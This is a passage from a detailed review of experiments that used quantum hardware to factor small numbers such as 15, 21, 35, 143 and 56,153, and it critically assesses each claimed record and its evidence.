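Several physicists tried to settle whether NMR experiments involve genuine quantum processing by building classical models of them. Menicucci and Caves built one that reproduces every measurement in experiments with up to about 12 qubits. In their model, each nucleus has definite properties at all times, and after every gate it gets new ones by weighted random selection. Setting the weights, however, requires tracking the entire quantum state, which takes about 4^N variables for N qubits. Menicucci and Caves called the model "terribly contrived" and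 conceded that the quantum character of NMR might lie in operations that have no efficient classical description. An earlier gate-by-gate model, presented in Schack and Caves's *Classical model for bulk-ensemble NMR quantum computation* (1999), did not reproduce all the quantum predictions. Schack and Caves judged the experiments by two criteria. One rules out genuine quantum processing for up to about 15 qubits and the other only for up to about 6, so the choice of criterion determines whether it is ruled out for a seven-qubit run.

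Laflamme and colleagues, some of whom did NMR experiments themselves, defended the method. They agreed that there was no entanglement but pointed out that the same pulses would produce it if the nuclei started in a pure state. They also doubted that entanglement is the right criterion, since some highly entangled computations are easy to simulate classically. They described how a quantum computer with one pure qubit and the rest completely random could efficiently estimate the trace of a large matrix, a task for which no efficient classical method is known.

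Later work gave this side some support. *Quantum Computing Without Entanglement* (Biham, Brassard and colleagues, 2003) showed that for two textbook problems, a quantum computer in an unentangled state can answer more reliably than any classical computer that makes the same number of queries. *Studies on the Role of Entanglement in Mixed-state Quantum Computation* (2008) proposed that any advantage in very noisy machines might come from quantum discord, a broader kind of non-classical correlation.

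For factoring, however, the critics have the stronger case. Linden and Popescu (1999), in *Good dynamics versus bad kinematics. Is entanglement needed for quantum computation?*, considered pseudo-pure states of the kind used in NMR. If the useful part is a fraction ε of the state, a measurement gives the right answer with probability about ε, so the user needs about 1/ε runs. They showed that a computer running Shor's algorithm can stay unentangled only if ε is at most 1/(1 + 2^m), where m is the number of qubits in the work register. For RSA-2048, m is 2,048, so an unentangled machine would need more than 2^2048 runs. Trying every possible divisor takes fewer than 2^1024 steps, because the smaller prime has at most 1,024 binary digits.

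Parker and Plenio had given an apparent counterexample by showing that Shor's algorithm also works with one pure qubit and otherwise random ones. But when they simulated small cases of this version in *Entanglement Simulations of Shor's Algorithm*, they found entanglement. When they added enough noise to remove it, the algorithm became much less efficient.

### Why the liquid could not grow

For encryption, the question of definition can stay open, because NMR fails either way: its signal shrinks too quickly as qubits are added. The factor N/2^N means that each additional qubit almost halves the signal. With 50 qubits, the useful part of the state would be about 10^-18, so only about one molecule in a sample of 10^18 would contribute. Beauregard's circuit needs nearly that many qubits to factor a seven-digit number. Linden and Popescu showed that entanglement is necessary but not sufficient,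 since a machine with such a weak signal needs exponentially many runs, or an exponentially larger sample, even if its qubits are entangled.

Cooling the nuclei could in theory solve this. The computer scientists Leonard Schulman and Umesh Vazirani had designed a procedure that concentrates the small excess of many nuclei in a few of them. Vandersypen's thesis reports a test of its basic step on three nuclei. The signal of one nucleus grew by about a quarter, compared with the half expected in an ideal experiment. The thesis concludes that the full procedure would need an impractically large number of nuclei at room temperature, and that decay would counteract it in larger systems.

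This explains the careful wording of the 2001 paper. Vandersypen and colleagues wrote that their method was scalable in principle, citing Schulman and Vazirani, but that such scalability "is not implied by the present work". They valued the experiment for its techniques for controlling and modelling qubits. Their caution was right, because the run was not a first step towards factoring larger numbers on this hardware.

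### Photons and measured entanglement

In 2007 two groups independently factored 15 with photons, mainly to supply the entanglement that the NMR run had lacked. Each qubit was the polarization of one photon, with horizontal for one value and vertical for the other. Polarization hardly decays in free space, so decoherence is a minor problem. But photons barely affect each other, so an entangling gate has to rely on interference between photons that meet at a beam splitter, and it works only some of the time. The experimenters kept only the runs in which exactly one photon arrived at each detector, a practice called post-selection.

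Lu, Browne and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using photonic qubits*, repeated the easy case from 2001, base 11 with period 2. Two of the four work qubits never change in this case, so the team left those two out and needed only four photons, two for each register. Usable events were rare, at most 270 in two minutes of measurement. About half gave the outcome 10, which leads to the period 2, and the other half gave 00, which is a failure. An ideal machine would also succeed half the time.

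Lu and colleagues compared the measured frequency of each outcome with its ideal probability using the squared statistical overlap. You multiply the two numbers for each outcome, take the square root, add up the results and square the sum. Identical distributions score 1, and the experiment scored 0.99. A coin toss followed by a 0 would score 1, so the experiment's score doesn't show that the hardware was nearly perfect.

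The entanglement measurement is better evidence. The circuit should entangle three of the photons, and the team measured a fidelity of 74%, well above the 50% needed to prove that entanglement. They noticed that their output was considerably better than their entanglement, because noise hardly shows in an output that should be random. Like the NMR team, they warned that their result did not directly imply scalability.

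Lanyon and colleagues ran base 4, which has period 2, on three qubits and base 2, which has period 4, on four qubits. With base 4, the outcome that gives the period appeared in 48% of runs, against an ideal 50%. With base 2, the four outcomes appeared in 27%, 23%, 24% and 27% of runs, against an ideal 25% each. The joint states of the two registers were again much further from ideal, with fidelities of 59% and 68%, although both were demonstrably entangled.

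The group stored exponents instead of remainders in the period-4 circuit because storing remainders would have required six photons, too many to be practical. The best source at the time delivered six usable photons about twice a minute, and the group calculated that the unreliable gates would reduce this rate by a factor of a million. That would have left roughly one usable event a year.

They also found that the quantum Fourier transform is unnecessary when the period is a power of 2. Some qubits in the period register are then fully entangled with the work register, so their measured values are random whatever the transform does, and the others are not entangled with anything and return to 0. The transform took up 120 of the 720 milliseconds in the 2001 run but could not affect the result. Because every possible period for 15 is a power of 2, a run on 15 does not test the step meant to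 turn a hidden repetition into a readable period.

Two years later, in *Shor's quantum factoring algorithm on a photonic chip*, Politi, Matthews and O'Brien (2009) sent four photons through light channels on a silicon chip instead of through beam splitters on a laboratory bench. They used the compiled circuit for base 2 and period 4, without the Fourier transform. Each of the circuit's two entangling gates worked only once in nine attempts, so both worked together once in 81. The measured frequencies of the four outcomes matched the ideal ones with a fidelity of 99%.

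Three runs out of four succeed, more than the one half that Politi and colleagues reported. They counted two of the four outcomes as successes because those give the period 4, and they counted the outcome 100 as a failure that yields only the trivial factors 1 and 15. That outcome does suggest the wrong period, but the wrong period happens to produce a factor here, just as with base 7.

The new element was the chip, which is smaller and more stable than an arrangement of mirrors and crystals. Both properties matter for large circuits. However, the run is weaker evidence of quantum computation than the 2007 runs, because the paper includes only the output frequencies and no measurement of the entanglement between the registers.

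### A superconducting circuit

Lucero and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, were the first to run the algorithm on solid-state qubits. Their chip had four superconducting qubits and five resonators, small circuits that store or pass on single quanta of microwave energy. They made it from aluminium on sapphire using ordinary microfabrication and cooled it to about 0.025 degrees above absolute zero. They could design their qubits and adjust each one's frequency during the run, whereas an NMR group must find a suitable molecule.

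They chose base 4, which has period 2, and removed one redundant qubit from a four-qubit circuit. In 150,000 repetitions, the circuit succeeded 48.3% of the time, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points, so the shortfall from the ideal 50% was not due to chance. The output was also measurably less random than it should have been.

The group measured a fidelity of 75% after one entangling gate, 59% halfway through the circuit, and 54% at the end. This steady loss over just two entangling gates is a better indicator of the state of the hardware than the success rate of 48.3% out of 50%, which gives no hint of the loss.

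### Twenty-one and a period of three

All of these runs had periods of 2 or 4, so coin tosses could have produced their outputs. A University of Bristol group that included O'Brien, one of the makers of the photonic chip, chose 21 to avoid this problem. Martín-López, Laing and colleagues (2011) reported the experiment in *Experimental realisation of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using qubit recycling*, which *Nature Photonics* published in 2012. They used base 4. The powers of 4 leave remainders 1, 4, 16 and then 1 again when divided by 21, so the period is 3.

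An odd period r normally means picking another base, because the next step requires a^(r/2), which is usually not a whole number when r is odd. But 4 is a perfect square, so 4^(3/2) is 2^3, or 8. The neighbours of 8 are 7 and 9, and their greatest common divisors with 21 are 7 and 3. Not every square works. Base 16 also has period 3, and 16^(3/2) is 64, but 63 is a multiple of 21 and 65 shares no factor with 21. The Bristol group simulated the algorithm on the first 4,851 odd products of two primes, using bases that are even powers of 2. About 58% of these bases had odd periods, and about 36% of those led to factors.

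A period of 3 is a harder test because 3 does not divide any power of 2. The ideal peaks then fall between the possible outcomes, and the outcomes have unequal probabilities. With a two-digit exponent, the machine is in an equal superposition of these pairs:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4^x mod 21 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1 |

Only exponents 0 and 3 share a remainder, so only their arrows can reinforce or cancel each other. These arrows line up for outcome 0, point in opposite directions and cancel for outcome 2, and are at right angles for outcomes 1 and 3. Exponents 1 and 2 contribute equally to every outcome. The resulting probabilities are 3/8 for outcome 0, 1/8 for outcome 2, and 1/4 for each of the other two. If decoherence destroys the fixed relation between the arrows, all four probabilities become 1/4. An uneven output is therefore direct evidence of interference, evidence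 that a run on 15 cannot provide.

The experiment used two photons. One served as the control qubit and replaced a two-qubit period register. The other carried a qutrit, a system with three basic states instead of two, which replaced the five-qubit work register. The group used the three states for the remainders 1, 4 and 16. Smolin's group later listed the machine in its table of factoring experiments as having 1 + log 3 qubits, or about 2.6, compared with the ten that a circuit without shortcuts would need.

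Both ways of saving qubits have drawbacks. Choosing a work register with exactly three levels presupposes a period of 3, so the circuit contained the answer. Martín-López and colleagues also noted that packing a whole work register into one particle generally takes exponentially growing resources. To imitate recycling a qubit, they set up the apparatus for one possible first result, kept only the photons that agreed with it, and then did the same for the other result, rather than measuring and resetting a qubit during the run. This gives the same statistics, but each further round handled this way halves the share of runs that can be kept. Skosana and Tame rejected a similar workaround for their experiment on IBM's machines because it would have removed the algorithm's speed advantage.

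The measured probabilities matched the ideal ones with a fidelity of 99%, give or take 4 percentage points. A completely flat output would have scored 87.5% on the same measure, so the result is only about three error bars above noise, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

A second experiment strengthened the case. The group deliberately used 15 wrong angles as well as the correct one in the Fourier step and recorded how the output changed. Averaging over a range of these angles imitates an unstable machine, and it made the uneven distribution almost flat, as theory predicts. Smolin and colleagues, who were scathing about compiled circuits in general, singled out this test as a hallmark of a quantum-coherent process. The group also separately tested one of its two entangling gates and found correlations stronger than any classical system can produce.

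The run still did not find the period, which is 3. Two binary digits allow only the fractions 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and none of these leads to a denominator of 3. The candidates 4 and 2 both fail, since 4^4 leaves remainder 4 on division by 21 and 4^2 leaves 16. Skosana and Tame made this objection in 2021 and added a third digit. The most likely outcomes other than 0 are then 3/8 and 5/8, from which the continued fraction method gives the nearby fractions 1/3 and 2/3.

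Martín-López and colleagues showed that their output had the uneven shape that a period of 3 should produce, which they could recognise because they knew the period. Carelessly written software could even have "factored" 21 from their data. The wrong candidate periods 4 and 2 both lead to the correct factor 3, because 4^2 − 1 = 15 and 4 − 1 = 3 each share the factor 3 with 21.

### The runs compared

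The experimenters knew the period of their base in advance in every run up to 2012, so no run passes the test of an independently chosen base. The table shows how the runs did on the other checks. "Simplified" means the circuit wrote real remainders into the work register but used the known starting value to save gates. "Replaced" means the register held exponents instead, which requires knowing the period beforehand.

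| Year and source | Hardware | Number | Base | Period | Qubits | Multiplications | Output differs from coin tosses? | Entanglement measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, Vandersypen and colleagues | Nuclei in a liquid | 15 | 11 | 2 | 7 | Simplified | No | None present |
| 2001, same team | Nuclei in a liquid | 15 | 7 | 4 | 7 | Simplified | No | None present |
| 2007, Lu and colleagues | Photons | 15 | 11 | 2 | 4 | Simplified | No | Yes |
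| 2007, Lanyon and colleagues | Photons | 15 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Simplified | No | Yes |
| 2007, same team | Photons | 15 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Replaced | No | Yes |
| 2009, Politi and colleagues | Photons on a chip | 15 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Replaced | No | Not reported |
| 2012, Lucero and colleagues | Superconducting circuit | 15 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Simplified | No | Yes |
| 2012, Martín-López and colleagues | Photons | 21 | 4 | 3 (not recovered) | 1, plus a qutrit | Replaced | Yes | For one gate |

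## The runs since 2015: trapped ions, cloud machines and the attempt at thirty-five

### Five calcium ions

In the runs up to 2012, the experimenters had tailored the multiplications to the few remainders that could occur, and nobody had measured a qubit, reset it and reused it during the same run. In 2015, Monz and colleagues, based in Innsbruck and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to address both limitations. They factored 15 with a row of five calcium ions in an electric trap. Two energy levels of each ion served as 0 and 1, and laser pulses served as gates.

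Four ions formed the work register, and the fifth replaced a period register of three qubits, which is why the team speaks of seven qubits although it had only five ions. After each measurement the team reset the fifth ion with laser light, cooled the row again and chose the next pulses according to the result. Many of the pulses hit every ion at once. To keep some ions out of an operation, the team moved their states to two other energy levels, which the pulses did not affect, and moved them back afterwards.

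Each run had three rounds, which multiplied by a^4, then a^2, then a. The first round changed nothing, because a^4 leaves remainder 1 for every usable base. At the start of the second round the work register still held 1, so for the bases with period 4 (2, 7, 8 and 13) the circuit only had to turn 1 into 4. The third round used a full multiplier, which works for any number in the register. The team also tested the multipliers separately by feeding in known values.

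Earlier groups had shortened even the one multiplication per run that this team did in full. The shortcut in the second round is fair because every factoring run starts with a 1 in the work register. For RSA-2048, the same trick would save one multiplication out of about 4,000. For base 11, which has period 2, only the third round did anything, and the team used a shortened circuit for it. They did not run base 4.

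An ideal machine gives the correct period in 50% of runs. Uniform noise would give it in 25% of runs when the period is 4, because two of the eight possible outcomes reveal that period, and in 12.5% when the period is 2, because only one does. The ions gave the correct period in 50% to 56% of runs for the four bases with period 4, and in 47% for base 11, which has period 2. The uncertainty was 2 percentage points, so these results are clearly better than uniform noise. The 56% for base 2 exceeds the ideal 50%, so some error must have raised the success rate. Monz and colleagues calculated that about eight runs are enough to find the period with 99% confidence.

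The squared statistical overlap with the ideal output was between 0.96 and 0.97 for the bases with period 4 and 0.90 for base 11, which has period 2. Output spread evenly over all eight outcomes would score 0.5 for period 4 and 0.25 for period 2. Base 11 scored lowest although it is the easiest base, partly because the same amount of noise lowers the score more when only two of the eight outcomes are correct.

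### The critics, and a classical device that scored as well

Cao and Liu (2016), in *A Note On One Realization of a Scalable Shor Algorithm*, wrote that the ion-trap experiment had no relation to Shor's algorithm. They argued that its period register was far too small, since Shor's rule requires eight qubits and the register had only one. With one qubit, they wrote, the outcome can only be 0 or 1, and the continued fraction step is impossible.

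This overlooks the recycling of the one ion, which produced three binary digits. That is still fewer than eight, but Johansson and Larsson (2019) point out in *Quantum Simulation Logic, Oracles, and the Quantum Advantage* that having fewer digits does no harm when factoring 15. The periods for 15 are all powers of 2, so two digits describe the ideal output completely, and measuring more would only add noise.

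Cao and Liu also objected that the circuit differed from base to base, when a proper method should work for any base. This is true, but nearly every practical version of Shor's algorithm builds precalculated constants into its circuit. Finally, they said that the physicist Alexei Kitaev had never proposed the recycling scheme the ion-trap team credited to him. Even if they are right, this affects only who deserves credit, because Griffiths and Niu had described the method in 1996.

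Johansson and Larsson raised a better objection, which follows from their own defence of the three digits. Anyone who knows that three digits are enough has already seen the period in the list of multiplication constants, so building the circuit solves the problem. They concluded that the ion-trap run was more a check that the hardware could approximate the ideal quantum statistics without a compiled circuit than a factoring of 15. They still called it the most advanced demonstration up to that time.

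They then showed how little those statistics prove. They built an entirely classical device from ordinary transistors that imitates each qubit with two bits, one for its value and one for a simplified version of its phase, the direction of its arrows. Electronic noise supplied the randomness. They ran the multiplication circuits for 15 on it and took a million samples for each base:

| Base | Period | Ions: correct period | Ions: overlap | Classical device: overlap |
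|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 56% | 0.968 | 0.9999 |
| 4 | 2 | not run | not run | 0.9999 |
| 7 | 4 | 51% | 0.964 | 0.933 |
| 8 | 4 | 54% | 0.966 | 0.984 |
| 11 | 2 | 47% | 0.901 | 0.9999 |
| 13 | 4 | 50% | 0.972 | 0.984 |

The classical device came closer to the ideal than the ions for four of the five bases both groups tested, and it gave the correct period in half of its runs, as a perfect quantum computer would. Unlike the coin tosses that can imitate a run on 15, it worked through the circuit gate by gate. It could not be developed into a code-breaker, because its simplified phases cause systematic errors that grow with the number being factored. A score close to 1 for the number 15 is therefore not evidence that a device is a quantum computer.

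### Fifteen, 21 and 35 on an IBM chip

Amico, Saleem and Kumph (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Shor's Factoring Algorithm on IBM Q*, tried larger numbers on a chip with sixteen superconducting qubits. They needed five qubits for 15, six for 21 and seven for 35. They used base 2 for 21 and base 4 for 35. Both have period 6, so coin tosses cannot reproduce the ideal output.

The chip could not reset a qubit during a run or choose later gates according to a measurement, so the group cut each circuit into three, each producing one binary digit. Between circuits, a classical computer worked out what state the work register should be in, and the next circuit began by preparing it. Amico and colleagues argued that this adds only a moderate number of gates. But the classical computer has to keep track of everything in the work register, a task meant for the quantum computer. Here the register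 held at most four remainders between circuits, but for a large number the list would soon become too long to manage.

Cutting the circuit also made the task easier for the hardware, because errors could not build up from one part to the next. The group simplified the multiplication circuits by inspection. For 21, they designed four versions of the last multiplication, one for each combination of earlier results.

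Three digits are too few for the continued fraction method to work reliably with a period of 6. The group instead ran each circuit 1,000 times, compared the measured frequencies with the ideal ones for every period from 2 to 7, and chose the best match. For 15, this gave the correct periods, with overlaps of 0.97 for base 2 and 0.92 for base 11.

For 21 the best match was also correct, but its overlap was only 0.78. This low score is puzzling, because the ideal pattern for period 6 is fairly flat, and perfectly flat output would have scored about 0.97 against it. Amico and colleagues report that the frequencies had the right shape but were all off by about the same amount, which cannot happen if they add up to 100%. There is still some evidence of a signal, since the data matched period 6 better than period 7, and flat noise would have matched period 7 better.

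For 35, the output best matched a period of 7, with an overlap of 0.99, while the correct period of 6 came second with 0.98. Flat noise would score about 0.99 and 0.97, so the output was close to noise. The group blamed accumulated errors in the two-qubit gates, whose fidelity was 95% to 98%, and concluded that the algorithm "fails to factor N=35".

The widely repeated claim that a quantum computer factored 35 with a 14% success rate comes from the same paper. Amico and colleagues did write that the experiment succeeded about 14% of the time, but they got this figure from the overlap between two bell curves, not by counting successful runs. They drew a curve around each of the two best scores, with a width that reflected the statistical uncertainty. The overlap, 0.14, was their estimate of the chance that 6, the correct period, should have ranked first instead of the wrong period that the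 analysis picked.

### Twenty-one on five qubits

Two years later, Skosana and Tame ran a circuit for factoring 21 in one piece on two newer IBM machines. They used the Bristol group's base, 4, and a compiled work register of two qubits. The first version of the circuit had more than 40 controlled-NOT gates, so many that its output looked like uniform noise.

They replaced each Toffoli gate with a version that needs three controlled-NOT gates instead of six. This version also flips the sign of the amplitude of one of the eight possible input states, which would normally spoil the interference, but that input never occurs in this circuit. The final circuit had 25 controlled-NOT gates, including those needed because the chips connect only some pairs of qubits.

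The outcomes 3 and 5 give the correct period. A perfect machine returns one of them in about 47% of runs, and uniform noise would do so in 25%. Both IBM machines did so in about 35%. On average, a user would need about three runs to find the period, compared with four if the outcomes were random, an advantage too small to matter in practice for factoring 21.

Skosana and Tame repeated the circuit more than 800,000 times on each machine, enough to show that the advantage was real. They also measured how far the whole distribution was from the ideal one, on a scale where 0 means identical. After correction for known measurement errors, the machines scored 0.17 and 0.18, while uniform noise would score 0.43. Neither machine passed a test for entanglement among all five qubits, which requires a 75% overlap with the intended state; they reached 63% and 68%. The same data did show entanglement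 between the period register and the work register.

### Circuits that nobody tailored by hand

By 2025 IBM's public machines had much lower error rates. In *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms*, Bagourd, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues (2025) tested one with 133 qubits and an error rate of about 0.27% per two-qubit gate. Their software built the multipliers automatically from N and the base. For small numbers it could convert the complete multiplication table into gates, which is impossible for large ones. The period registers had nine to eleven qubits, close to or above the size Shor's rule requires.

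The group marked a window around each place where the ideal output has a peak and counted how many measurements fell inside. They then asked whether there were more of these hits than random numbers would produce:

| Number | Base | Period | Hits expected from random numbers | Hits measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 4 | 25.8% | 36.2% |
| 21 | 2 | 6 | 16.7% | 24.1% |
| 35 | 4 | 6 | 17.0% | 18.3% |
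| 35 | 8 | 4 | 25.4% | 27.9% |

Chance almost certainly doesn't explain the results for 15 and 21. For 35 with base 4, random numbers would do at least as well about once in 85 attempts, so the result missed the group's threshold of one in 100. Base 8 passed the test, but the excess over chance was tiny. Bagourd and colleagues concluded that 35 is near the limit of what the machine can do.

Their comparison with random numbers is the right kind of test, but it leaves some doubts. An ideal run on 15 would land in the windows every time, whereas the group's noiseless simulation did so only about twice as often as random numbers, so the circuit or the analysis may have been flawed. One of the windows also surrounds the outcome 0. Superconducting qubits tend to decay to 0, so decay could add hits unrelated to the period.

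The result for 21 deserves particular caution. Gidney's circuit for this number has roughly 2,400 entangling gates, so at an error rate of 0.27% per gate, only about one run in 700 would finish without an error. An excess of seven percentage points is surprisingly large for a circuit of that size. The software may have found a much shorter circuit, or the excess may come partly from decay.

The hits also don't show that the group found the period, because they used the known period to place the windows. They discarded some experiments because the machine was badly calibrated that day. The readout error of a single qubit varied between 0.6% and 7.8% over the surrounding months. They tried to run their circuits on other companies' machines through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, but the services failed to translate the circuits for any of the hardware.

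### Regev's algorithm

In 2023 the computer scientist Oded Regev proposed a variant of Shor's algorithm with a shorter circuit. It uses the squares of several small numbers instead of one base, and looks for exponents that make the product of their powers leave remainder 1 when divided by N. The same product with the original numbers in place of their squares gives a number whose square leaves remainder 1, and this number usually yields factors as a^(r/2) does in Shor's algorithm. Each run gives only partial information about the exponents, so factoring an n-bit number takes slightly more than √n runs. A classical procedure called lattice reduction then combines the results.

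In June 2025, Yang, Yan and colleagues ran Regev's algorithm on an IBM machine to factor 35 (*Space-Optimized and Experimental Implementations of Regev's Quantum Factoring Algorithm*, 2025). They used the small numbers 2 and 3, whose squares are 4 and 9. Their circuit had nine qubits, six for the exponents and three for a compiled work register. To keep the circuit short, they calculated the multiplication constants in advance, which they note gives up the speed advantage of Regev's method.

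The example is almost trivial because 4 × 9 = 36, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 35, so both exponents can be 1. This gives 2 × 3 = 6, the same base that makes 35 easy for Shor's algorithm. An ideal run returns a pair of fractions that add up to a whole number, such as 3/8 and 5/8, and the classical procedure uses several such pairs to establish that equal exponents work.

On the real machine, the correct pairs were much rarer than they should have been, but still among the more frequent outcomes. Yang and colleagues chose four pairs to demonstrate the classical step, all of them correct. They compared the machine's output with simulations but not with random numbers, so the experiment does not show that the quantum computer helped find the factors.

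A year later, Falcó Pomares, Rodríguez-Almazán and colleagues (2026), in *From Period Finding to Lattice Sampling*, compared the two algorithms directly. They factored 15 with each of them on an IBM machine and on QMIO, a quantum computer at a supercomputing centre in Galicia, Spain. They designed short multiplication circuits specially for 15. For Regev's algorithm they used 4 and 49, which are the same number modulo 15, since 49 leaves remainder 4. They recorded how much of the output fell on the four most frequent outcomes:

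| Algorithm | Possible outcomes | Ideal | IBM | QMIO | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shor | 8 | 100% | 92% | 56% | 50% |
| Regev | 16 | 94% | 65% | 29% | 25% |

QMIO's output was practically random for both algorithms. On the IBM machine, the output of Regev's algorithm lost more structure than that of Shor's, even though Regev's circuit was about 30% shorter. Falcó Pomares and colleagues suspect that the additional steps in Regev's algorithm, such as preparing an uneven starting distribution, are sensitive to noise. The output percentages show how concentrated the results were, but not whether the frequent results were correct. The group did not measure how often each machine's output led to a factor.

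### A cavity that counts photons

The best run on 15 so far dates from August 2026. In *Demonstrating advantages of dynamic quantum circuits on a hybrid superconducting qubit—cavity processor*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) replaced the work register with a superconducting cavity, a small metal chamber that stores microwave photons for up to about a millisecond. The number of photons in the cavity represented the remainder, and a single superconducting qubit controlled the multiplications. The team measured, reset and reused this qubit, as the Innsbruck group had done with its fifth ion.

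They ran all six bases that can factor 15, and the overlap with the ideal output was between 0.9977 and 0.9988. The shortfall from a perfect overlap of 1 was at least ten times smaller than in the ion-trap run. They left out the first of the three rounds, which has no effect on the result.

This score is weak evidence, like every other score for 15, because the classical device from 2019 reached 0.9999 for three of the bases. Another experiment on the same hardware is better evidence. Wu and colleagues used eight rounds of measuring and resetting to estimate an angle that they had set themselves, and the error was always below a thousandth of a full circle. Many of these angles were not round binary fractions, so the ideal outputs had uneven distributions that coin tosses cannot reproduce, and the measured outputs matched them well. The hardware can therefore run the loop of measurement,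 reset and adjusted rotation that Shor's algorithm needs for larger numbers.

The cavity is harder to extend. Storing a remainder as a number of photons takes about N energy levels, where N is the number being factored, so each additional binary digit in N doubles the number of levels needed. The team also used a computer to optimise the control pulses for each multiplication, and the pulses were already less accurate for high photon numbers. They propose linking several cavities, which would avoid the doubling but would require entangling gates between them.

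### Fifteen, 21 or 35?

Sources disagree about the largest number that Shor's algorithm has factored because they use different definitions of factoring:

| Largest number | What counts as factoring | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The circuit performs the modular multiplications | Gidney |
| 21 | The measured outcomes lead to the correct period, even with a compiled circuit | Skosana and Tame |
| 21 | An automatically built circuit produces clearly more hits than chance | Bagourd and colleagues |
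| 35 | Selected outcomes of a compiled circuit lead to the factors | Yang and colleagues |

Even under one definition, the date of the first factoring can vary. Gidney credits the 2001 NMR run with the first factoring of 15, but says that anyone who doubts that NMR machines were quantum computers should credit the 2015 ion-trap run. Skosana and Tame do not count the Bristol group's 2012 run as a factoring of 21.

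Much of the number 35's reputation comes from careless citation. Amico and colleagues concluded that their attempt to factor 35 had failed, but Skosana and Tame described the experiment as a demonstration of factoring 15, 21 and 35, and Bagourd and colleagues reported the 14% as a success rate. Willsch, Willsch and their group included 35 in their list of runs that did not oversimplify, but that criterion concerns the design of the circuit, not the quality of the output.

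Gidney's definition is the most useful for judging the threat to encryption because it requires the circuit to perform the multiplications, which take most of the computing resources when the number is large. Under this definition, the record is 15. By his count, a circuit that performs the multiplications for 21 needs more than a hundred times as many entangling gates as one for 15. He wrote this in August 2025, a few months before Bagourd and colleagues published their run on 21. That run is the closest anyone has come to meeting his definition with a number above 15, but confirming that it does would require a published gate count and a period recovered from the data.

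None of the runs since 2015 used logical qubits. The record for breaking elliptic-curve keys is no more impressive. In the largest claimed break, of a 15-bit key for Project Eleven's prize, the quantum computer's output did no better than random numbers. The numbers well above 35 that some sources cite, such as 253, were factored with hybrid methods that use a different algorithm.

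## Large numbers "factored" by other methods

Since 2012 several groups have announced that quantum hardware factored numbers far larger than 35, some as long as an RSA-2048 key. Most of these groups used optimization rather than Shor's algorithm. They turned factoring into a search for the settings that give a formula its lowest value. Physicists call the formula's value the energy, because they can build a device whose physical energy follows the formula and let it settle into its lowest state.

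### Long multiplication in reverse

The simplest formula of this kind is (N − pq)^2, which is zero when p times q equals N and positive otherwise. For large N, its values span a range too wide for hardware to reproduce. Experimenters therefore usually write out the multiplication in binary and turn each column into a separate condition. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2011) did this for 143, which is 11 × 13, in *Quantum Factorization of 143 on a Dipolar-Coupling NMR system*.

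They assumed that both factors have four binary digits. The first digit of each is then 1, and so is the last, because 143 is odd. Call the first factor 1ba1 and the second 1dc1, where a, b, c and d are the unknown digits. Long multiplication looks like this, with the value of each column at the top:

| | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1ba1 × 1 | | | | | 1 | b | a | 1 |
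| 1ba1 × c | | | | c | bc | ac | c | |
| 1ba1 × d | | | d | bd | ad | d | | |
| 1ba1 × 1 | | 1 | b | a | 1 | | | |
| 143 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column, together with anything carried from the right, must produce the digit in the bottom row. With ten possible carries and four unknown digits, the problem has 14 unknowns and would need at least 14 qubits. But most of the unknowns disappear quickly:

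- In the twos column, a + c must be odd. It can only be 0, 1 or 2, so it is 1. Nothing carries over, and ac is 0.
- In the fours column, b + d must be odd, so it is also 1, again with no carry.
- In the eights column, 2 + bc + ad must be odd, so bc + ad is 1.

These three equations determine the factors, and the corresponding energy function is (a + c − 1)^2 + (b + d − 1)^2 + (bc + ad − 1)^2. Setting every digit to 0 gives an energy of 3. Only two of the 16 possible settings give an energy of 0, one for 11 × 13 and one for 13 × 11.

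If a is 1, then c is 0, so the third equation requires d to be 1, and b must be 0. The factors are 1011 and 1101 in binary, or 11 and 13. The quantum computer's task was to find this solution, which can also be worked out by hand in these few steps.

### From 143 to 56,153

Xu and colleagues used the hydrogen nuclei of a liquid-crystal sample as four qubits. Their method, adiabatic quantum computing, starts with an energy function whose lowest-energy state is easy to prepare. The experimenters then change it into the function for their problem. If they do this slowly enough, the system stays in its lowest-energy state, which at the end encodes the answer. The smaller the gap between the lowest energy and the next one, the more slowly they must make the change, and a very small gap can make the process impractically slow.

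Xu and colleagues approximated the gradual change with 20 steps lasting 60 milliseconds in total. After they corrected the data for decay during the run, the two settings for 11 and 13 stood out clearly. They believed that 143 was the largest number factored by quantum computing up to then, and wrote that this showed the practical importance of adiabatic algorithms.

Two years after the experiment appeared in a journal, the record rose to 56,153 without a new experiment. Dattani and Bryans (2014), in *Quantum factorization of 56153 with only 4 qubits*, found that the equations for 3,599, 11,663 and 56,153 reduce to the same form as those for 143. They concluded that the 2012 run had factored these numbers too. The factors of 56,153 are 241 and 233, which differ in only two binary digits (11110001 and 11101001). A classical program worked out eight of the factors' twelve unknown binary digits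 and left four for the quantum computer.

Dattani and Bryans acknowledged that a classical computer needs at most 16 guesses to solve the remaining equations, and that the reduction would not break large RSA keys unless the user knew in advance that the factors differed in two places. They also found that factors differing in three places leave six unknowns instead of four. If that pattern continued, an ordinary RSA-2048 key would leave about a thousand unknowns, because two random 1,024-bit primes differ in about half of their digits.

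Numbers like these are also easy to factor with a method that Pierre de Fermat described in the 17th century for numbers whose two factors are close together. To factor a number N, the method starts with the first whole number whose square is at least N, subtracts N from that square, and checks whether the difference is itself a square. If it is not, the method moves on to the next whole number. For 56,153, the first candidate is 237. Its square is 56,169, which is 16 more than N, and 16 is 4^2. The factors are therefore 237 − 4 and 237 + 4. Fermat's method also solves 143, 3,599 and 11,663 at the first step.

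Another group factored 551 with three NMR qubits. *Hybrid scheme for factorization* (2016) describes how "simple classical routines" first reduced the number of qubits needed. The group believed that the overall procedure was still efficient, but such a small example cannot support that conclusion.

### Thirteen digits on three qubits

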